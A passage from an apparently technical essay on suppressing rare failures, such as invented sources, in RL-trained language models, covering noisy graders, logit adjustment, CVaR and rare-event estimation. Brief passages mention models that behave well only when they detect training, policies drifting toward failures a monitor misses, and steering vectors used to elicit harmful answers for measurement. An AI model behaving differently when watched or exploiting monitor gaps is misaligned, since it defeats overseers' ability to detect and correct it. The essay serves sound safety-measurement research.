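This correction has no effect under GRPO, as Cai and colleagues point out. It only shifts and rescales the rewards, and group standardisation removes both changes. If GRPO subtracted the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, the correction would leave only a factor of $1/J$, which acts like a higher learning rate. When the grader's errors are random and occur at a constant rate, there is nothing else to correct.

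The forward correction needs only the false-alarm rate, $a$. It weights accepted answers by $a$ and flagged ones by $a - 1$. Acceptable answers therefore get an average weight of zero and failures get $-J$, so the average update points in the right direction. But these weights equal the observed reward minus a fixed baseline of $1 - a$. The average update is therefore the same as in REINFORCE with uncorrected labels, and any advantage over that method must come from lower noise.

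Both corrections did well in tests by Cai and colleagues, who applied the corrected values without the usual standardisation. Some of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from that change. In one test, the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after uncorrected training, but 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the simple theory the uncorrected run should have improved. Its decline suggests that errors linked to format can do damage that $J$ does not measure.

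Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong answer keys, giving it the true error rates. With half of the keys wrong, it did not clearly improve on ordinary GRPO. On the database questions, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data. No single error rate describes a data set in which $J$ is positive for some questions and negative for others, so a correction based on one rate cannot reverse the updates that go the wrong way.

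Yang and colleagues tested other remedies from classification with half of the keys wrong. Their averages on the mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | With reachable keys | With unreachable keys |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Small-loss selection | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6% | 38.1% |
| Relabelling | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Small-loss selection trains on the examples with the lowest loss, because a classifier tends to fit correct labels before wrong ones. In GRPO, a small loss often means that all the answers in a group earned the same reward, so the method selects prompts that provide no learning signal. It would work even worse for rare failures, because it would favour groups in which no failure occurred.

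Label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, and the confidence penalty, which discourages overconfident predictions, had little effect. Relabelling worked best. Yang and colleagues replaced an answer key with the model's most common answer if that answer had been growing more common and had remained the most common over several passes. This suits mathematics problems with a single correct answer. The assistant's trainer cannot use it directly, because the assistant may often cite an article that does not exist.

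The trainer could have a second grader recheck the flags instead. This takes little extra grading when failures are rare, since the first grader flags only 1,089 of 100,000 answers. Suppose the second grader has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It then confirms 81 of the 90 caught failures and about 10 of the 999 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. The miss rate rises from 10% to 19%, but the share of 16-answer groups containing a false alarm falls from 15% to 0.16%.

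In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, rechecking rejected answers did not reliably help by itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 31.6% with a rule-based checker, 30.1% when a small language model rechecked the rejections, and 33.7% when those rechecks also supplied the error rate for the forward correction. The overlap between judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments is another reason not to assume that checkers make independent mistakes. A catalogue search and a language model probably overlap less than two language models do.

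Rechecking flagged answers can't reveal the failures the grader missed, because it accepted those answers. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the assistant's grader accepts 98,911 of 100,000 answers, including 10 with invented sources, so an auditor would have to check about 9,900 accepted answers to find one. The trainer could instead give the grader failures from a proposal distribution and count how many it misses. That measures the miss rate for the kinds of failure the proposal distribution produces, but the policy may be producing others.

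## Suppressing a behaviour is a different goal from predicting a class

Most remedies for class imbalance make a model output the rare class more often. This suits the bank, which wants its classifier to flag more fraudulent payments, but not the assistant's trainer, who wants invented sources to appear less often. Under the recognition premise, the two are mistakenly treated as the same kind of task.

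### Logit adjustment in a generator

Logit adjustment shows the conflict. Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is lowest when the classifier predicts the label under which the input is most likely, the $y$ with the largest $P(x \mid y)$. By Bayes' rule, $P(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, so the classifier should divide its probability for each class by the frequency of that class. In logits, the division becomes the subtraction $f_y(x) - \log \pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is that frequency.

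Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the classifier gives one payment a 2% chance of fraud. Dividing by the class frequencies gives 0.02/0.01 = 2 for fraud and 0.98/0.99 ≈ 0.99 for honest. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a fraud probability of about 67%, so the classifier flags the payment. The real chance of fraud is still 2%. It would be 67% if half of all payments were fraudulent, and the bank uses the 67% figure only to decide which payments to check.

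A generator samples from its probabilities. If the assistant has a 2% chance of inventing a source on some prompt, the same shift raises that chance to 67%. In the running example, the failure rate is 0.1%, and a shift based on that rate would make the assistant invent a source in half of its answers.

An engineer could turn the shift around. Sanchez Aimar, Jonnarth and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition*, describe a more general rule, which they credit to Hong and colleagues, for any target frequency:

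$$f_y(x) + \log\frac{\pi_y^{\text{target}}}{\pi_y^{\text{train}}}$$

Setting equal targets for all classes recovers the balanced version. Setting the target for invented sources to one in a million, instead of one in 1,000, lowers their logit by 6.9 and reduces the failure rate to that level. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, with a shift of $-c/\beta$. But the rule applies only when there is a single logit for "invents a source", and a generator spreads that behaviour over millions of possible inventions. The bank's classifier has a single logit for the class it flags, but this target would nearly stop it from flagging anything.

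### The grader is a classifier

The grader does sort its inputs into classes. If it is a trained model, its training data probably contains few invented sources, and the remedies for imbalance apply to it as they do to the bank's classifier.

In the simplest case, even the balanced error is the right target. A grader that misses a share $\mu$ of failures and flags a share $a$ of acceptable answers has a balanced error of $(\mu + a)/2$, so

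$$J = 1 - \mu - a = 1 - 2 \times \text{balanced error}$$

When the grader's errors are random, $J$ sets the size of the average REINFORCE update, so plain REINFORCE trains fastest with the grader that has the lowest balanced error. That grader remains the best choice as the policy improves, because balanced error does not depend on how common failures are. False alarms harm GRPO with very large groups more than missed failures do, so there the trainer should accept more misses to reduce false alarms.

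This depends on failures continuing to look the way they did in the grader's training data. On-policy training can change that, as in the experiments where policies moved towards failures that a monitor missed. So can the grader's own training. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used the logit-adjusted loss to fine-tune CLIP, a large pretrained image model, on data with many rare classes. Compared with training only a new output layer, fine-tuning all the parameters raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones. Overall accuracy was lower on two data sets, at 72.9% against 73.5% on one and 46.4% against 48.5% on the other. Full fine-tuning had made the model's features for rare classes differ between training and test pictures. Adjusting between 0.1% and 2% of the parameters avoided most of the damage. A trainer with few examples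 of invented sources might do well to fine-tune a language model grader just as lightly, although these results are for images.

The shift also needs accurate probabilities. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Sanchez Aimar and colleagues note that imbalance makes this worse. Suppose a grader trained on data with 1% failures gives a 0.2% chance of failure to an answer whose true chance is 2%. The shift raises this estimate to only 17%, so the answer passes. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues address overconfidence with mixup, which trains the model on blends of two examples and their labels. Menon and colleagues suggest temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant.

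Correcting twice for the same imbalance can do harm. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on images in 100 classes, with an imbalance ratio of 100. With logit adjustment, its method was 26.1% accurate on rare classes and 62.4% accurate on common ones. Adding class-balanced resampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it to 48.7% on common ones, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. In a grader, the equivalent of the lower accuracy on common classes would be many false alarms.

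### Counting failures instead of classes

What matters in suppressing a behaviour is how much harm it does:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of outputs} \times \text{failures per output} \times \text{severity}$$

An assistant that gives a million answers a day and invents a source in 1 of every 1,000 produces 1,000 invented sources a day. If it invented a source in 1 of every 10,000, it would produce 100 a day and do a tenth of the harm. The plain error rate is therefore a good measure here, although it is useless for judging a fraud detector.

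Good training by the usual standard still allows a lot of failures. Suppose an acceptable answer earns at most 1, a failure earns at most $1-c$, and the best policy earns 1 on average. A policy with failure rate $p$ then earns at most $1 - cp$. If its expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best, then $cp \le \epsilon$, so

$$p \le \frac{\epsilon}{c}$$

The guarantee cannot be tightened, because a policy that fails at exactly this rate and has no other fault is within $\epsilon$ of the best. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, it allows up to 1,000 invented sources in a million answers a day, a standard the assistant already meets before anyone trains it to stop inventing them.

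A trainer who watches the average reward is also unlikely to notice the difference. If ordinary variation in quality gives the rewards a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.001 between two policies equals two standard errors only when the trainer has scored about 320,000 answers from each.

### When harm and training signal fade together

The fading signal is arguably not a problem, because it fades only as the remaining harm does if the penalty is set to match the severity of a failure. In the one-logit model with penalty $c$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the failure logit is $-c\,d\,p(1-p)$. The expected harm per answer is $s\,d\,p$, where $s$ is the severity of one failure. When $c = s$, the size of the slope is the expected harm multiplied by $1-p$, which is close to 1. If a model has several rare faults, training therefore pushes hardest against the one that does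 the most expected harm.

The number of samples needed for each further reduction supports this view. With a learning rate of 0.1, cutting the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01% takes 90,000 sampled answers. If the deployed model gives a million answers a day, this prevents 900 invented sources daily. The next tenfold cut takes 900,000 samples and prevents 90 a day, and the one after that takes 9 million and prevents 9, so a trainer may reasonably make the first cut but not the third.

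This reasoning assumes the reward reflects severity. An invented source may do far more harm in an answer about drug doses than in one about film trivia. Suppose 1% of invented sources concern drug doses, and each of these does 1,000 times as much harm as any other. Then 10 of the 1,000 invented sources a day cause 91% of the harm, but with rewards of 1 and 0 they get only about 1% of the training signal.

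Raising their penalty to 1,000 restores the proportion under REINFORCE, but one answer in every 100,000 then causes an enormous update. Under GRPO it doesn't restore the proportion, because group standardisation cancels the change. If one of 16 answers fails and the others score equally, the failure gets an advantage of −3.9 whether its penalty is 1 or 1,000. A trainer who wants severity to count has to drop the standardisation or express severity some other way, for example by including more prompts about drug doses.

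The prompts in use also have to resemble those in training. If an assistant fails only on questions about legal history, and these make up 0.2% of training prompts but 20% of the prompts at a law firm, it does 100 times as much harm there as the training signal reflected. Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, gave a harmful answer roughly once in a million attempts, but 19% of the time for the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical shift, but users collectively try far more than 25 wordings.

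*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) lists further ways in which an event too rare to matter in training can become common in use. An attacker may search for inputs that cause it. A model may have learned a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but unwanted behaviour in new situations, or it may behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. In that last case, the failure rate in training would be near zero, so there would be almost no training signal to correct the failure, but the harm in deployment could be large.

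Finally, the argument assumes that harms add up, so that 100 small failures are about as bad as one failure 100 times as severe, and that no single failure is intolerable. Wu and Hilton point out that training can't be relied on to make a behaviour rare enough if even one occurrence would be catastrophic. An assistant that gives 365 million answers a year would need a failure rate below about 3 in 100 billion to keep the chance of any failure that year under 1%. In the one-logit model, reaching this rate takes $\eta t$ of about 36 billion.

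Small harms can also compound. *Low stakes alignment*, an online post about AI systems whose individual decisions matter little, warns that a situation can still deteriorate through many small steps if people cannot understand them. Invented references, for instance, might get into published articles and then into the catalogue that the grader consults.

The argument that harm is proportional to how often a behaviour occurs seems sound for invented sources in everyday answers, since each one does limited damage and readers can report it. The argument fails for behaviours that are disastrous even once, and it is doubtful wherever the reward ignores severity or users' prompts differ from the training prompts.

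### Worst cases and tails

A trainer who finds the average reward too forgiving can optimise a different quantity. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Its variational form, due to Rockafellar and colleagues, is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\nu}\Big\{\nu - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\nu - r,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

where the best $\nu$ lies at the edge of the tail. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Chaudhary and colleagues used CVaR to train language models on human feedback in 2024. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to another kind of generative model, arguing that an expected-reward objective gives too weak an incentive to improve the worst outcomes.

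With rewards of 1 and 0, CVaR equals $1 - p/\alpha$ when $p$ is at most $\alpha$, and 0 when $p$ is larger. The table applies this to the assistant, with $p = 0.1\%$ and a million answers a day.

| Worst fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR now | Weight on a small fall in $p$ | Daily inventions allowed within 0.001 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 10 | 100 |
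| 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

For a pass-or-fail reward, CVaR therefore amounts to a constant weight of $1/\alpha$ on failures. This tightens the guarantee but does not change the $1/t$ tail of the learning curve. If $\alpha$ is smaller than the failure rate, the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes consists entirely of failures, and preventing a few failures does not change its average. The trainer would have to start with a large $\alpha$ and reduce it as the policy improves.

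Worst-case reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the limit where $\alpha$ approaches zero, is the extreme case of this problem. A softmax policy gives every output some probability, so its worst possible output is always a failure, however unlikely that output is. The worst case over prompts is more useful, because a trainer can compare failure rates across prompts and work on the prompts with the highest rates.

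CVaR also requires a lot of sampling. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a trainer who samples from the policy and keeps only the worst outputs discards 99 of every 100. Zhao and colleagues regard this inefficiency as the central difficulty with such methods, and they train a proposal distribution to reduce it.

Optimising CVaR alone can also lower average quality. Suppose an assistant gives no source in 60% of its answers, a real one in 39.9% and an invented one in 0.1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and −1 respectively. Its average reward is 0.398. The worst 1% of its answers contains all the invented sources and otherwise only answers without a source, so its CVaR, the average reward over that 1%, is −0.1. An assistant that never cites anything has an average reward of 0 but a better CVaR, also 0. The first assistant's real references don't affect its CVaR because none of them is in the worst 1%. Ranking the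 assistants by average reward plus a multiple of CVaR avoids this result if the multiple is below about 4.

### Measuring a very low failure rate

A trainer who wants to promise a low failure rate has to measure it, which takes more samples as the rate falls. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This drops to about 5% when $np = 3$, so a sample of $n$ answers without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million answers without a failure.

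To have a good chance of passing this test, an assistant must fail much less often than the rate the test certifies. An assistant that failed once in a million answers would pass only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, it would have to fail less than about once in 13 million answers.

The result also applies only to the mixture of prompts in the test. If 0.2% of them concern legal history, three million clean answers include about 6,000 on that subject, so the upper bound on the failure rate there is 0.05%. The test also assumes a reliable grader. Random misses are easy to correct for: if the grader misses 10% of failures, the bound becomes $3.3/n$. But if it always accepts invented conference papers, clean answers provide no evidence about how often the model invents them, however many answers are tested.

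A test with one answer per prompt can be particularly misleading. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

Importance sampling can estimate low rates from fewer samples. A proposal distribution $q$ writes $k$ outputs, and the estimate is

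$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In training, these weights removed the extra influence of the oversampled failures. In measurement they are exactly what is needed, because the aim is to recover the natural rate. Suppose a proposal invents sources half the time but otherwise resembles the assistant, so that every invention has a weight of 0.002. From 500 outputs, the trainer can estimate the rate of 0.1% with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 answers for the same precision.

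Wu and Hilton's 2024 study was an early and very simplified test on language models. The researchers fed random inputs from eight distributions to transformers of one, two and four layers, and the task was to estimate how often a given token came out. The models always output their most likely token, so the study measured how rare the triggering prompts are, which corresponds to $d$ rather than $p$. For 256 tokens in each setting, the researchers ran more than 4 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs.

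Wu and Hilton tried two approaches. They used importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the token. With activation extrapolation, they fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and logits on ordinary inputs and extended it into the tail, which did not require finding an example. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat plain sampling. They remain interested in extrapolation because the probability of some events is easy to estimate even when an example is practically impossible to find, such as an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function.

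One way to score an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ is $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, where higher scores are worse. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so underestimating a danger is penalised more heavily than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of such scores because an underestimate may hide a real failure mode, while an overestimate may waste an auditor's time.

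Angell and colleagues brought importance sampling to chat models of ordinary size and to failures in whole answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect safe and unsafe answers and subtract the model's average activations on the first set from those on the second. The result is a steering vector.
2. Add a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes, which makes unsafe answers more likely. To keep the proposal close to the original model, mix the two models' token probabilities, or let the original take over after a certain number of tokens.
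3. Try many combinations of these settings on a small share of the prompts, and choose the one that best matches the original model's own harmful answers.
4. Sample from this proposal on all the prompts and compute the weighted average.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples across five models. The researchers report that weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested hallucination, which is the closest of these behaviours to inventing sources, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, with 20 prompts that invited each behaviour. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

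The comparison provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000, because it excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. Some published estimates are as low as one in 200 billion, which is too rare to check by sampling. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge that labels the answers affect the estimate.

If a proposal rarely produces one kind of failure, the estimate is usually too low, and nothing in the result reveals the error. Suppose the assistant invents journal articles in 0.09% of answers and conference papers in 0.01%, and the proposal produces many of the articles but only one invented paper per 100,000 outputs. In 99 of 100 tests with 1,000 outputs, no invented paper appears and the estimate is about 0.09%. In the remaining test, a paper appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate jumps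 to about 1.1%. The average over many tests is the correct 0.1%, but a trainer who runs only one test will probably miss the papers.

Other methods avoid a separate proposal. Multilevel splitting, used in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a rate of one in a million might be split into six stages, with one sample in ten surviving each stage, which a few thousand samples per stage can measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but keep shifting effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. They report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on both small and large models.

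These methods need a way to tell which partial answers are getting close to a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is hard. The ideal score for a partial answer is the probability that it will end in a failure. Before the first token, that score is the failure rate the researcher wants to know. Learning the score from ordinary samples is difficult because a failure turns up only once in every $1/p$ answers on average. The paper therefore uses a rougher signal to guide the search and defines the event separately. A catalogue check would define an invented source well enough, but it couldn't guide the search because it only passes or fails finished answers.

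Even with an estimated failure rate for each prompt, we don't know which prompts users will send. If a fraction $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a failure rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 exceeds $\tau$, then 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst cases in the rest well. They split the paraphrases at random, so paraphrases of the same request were probably in both parts, which makes prediction easier than it would be for real users' prompts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore seems right to treat exploring what rare outputs look like as a separate task from estimating how often they occur.

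### Precision and recall

The usual measures for a classifier with a rare class are precision, the share of its flags that are right, and recall, the share of rare cases that it flags. A policy does not classify anything, so neither measure applies to it. Both apply to the grader and to a filter that checks answers before users see them.

A filter's recall directly affects the expected harm, because the failures it misses are the ones that reach users. A filter with the same error rates as the assistant's grader would let through 100 of the 1,000 daily inventions. Its precision, again about 8%, determines how much checking or rewriting is needed for each failure it catches.

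Precision is a poor guide to progress, however, because it falls as training makes failures rarer. It also depends on how common failures are in the test set. This filter has a precision of 99% on a test set where half the answers are failures. Recall measured on such a test set stays the same in real use if the failures are of the same kinds.

To compare two assistants, we need both the policy's failure rate and the filter's recall. If an assistant invents a source in 0.1% of its answers and its filter has 99% recall, 10 answers per million get through with an invented source. If another assistant invents a source in only 0.01% of its answers but its filter has 50% recall, 50 per million get through.
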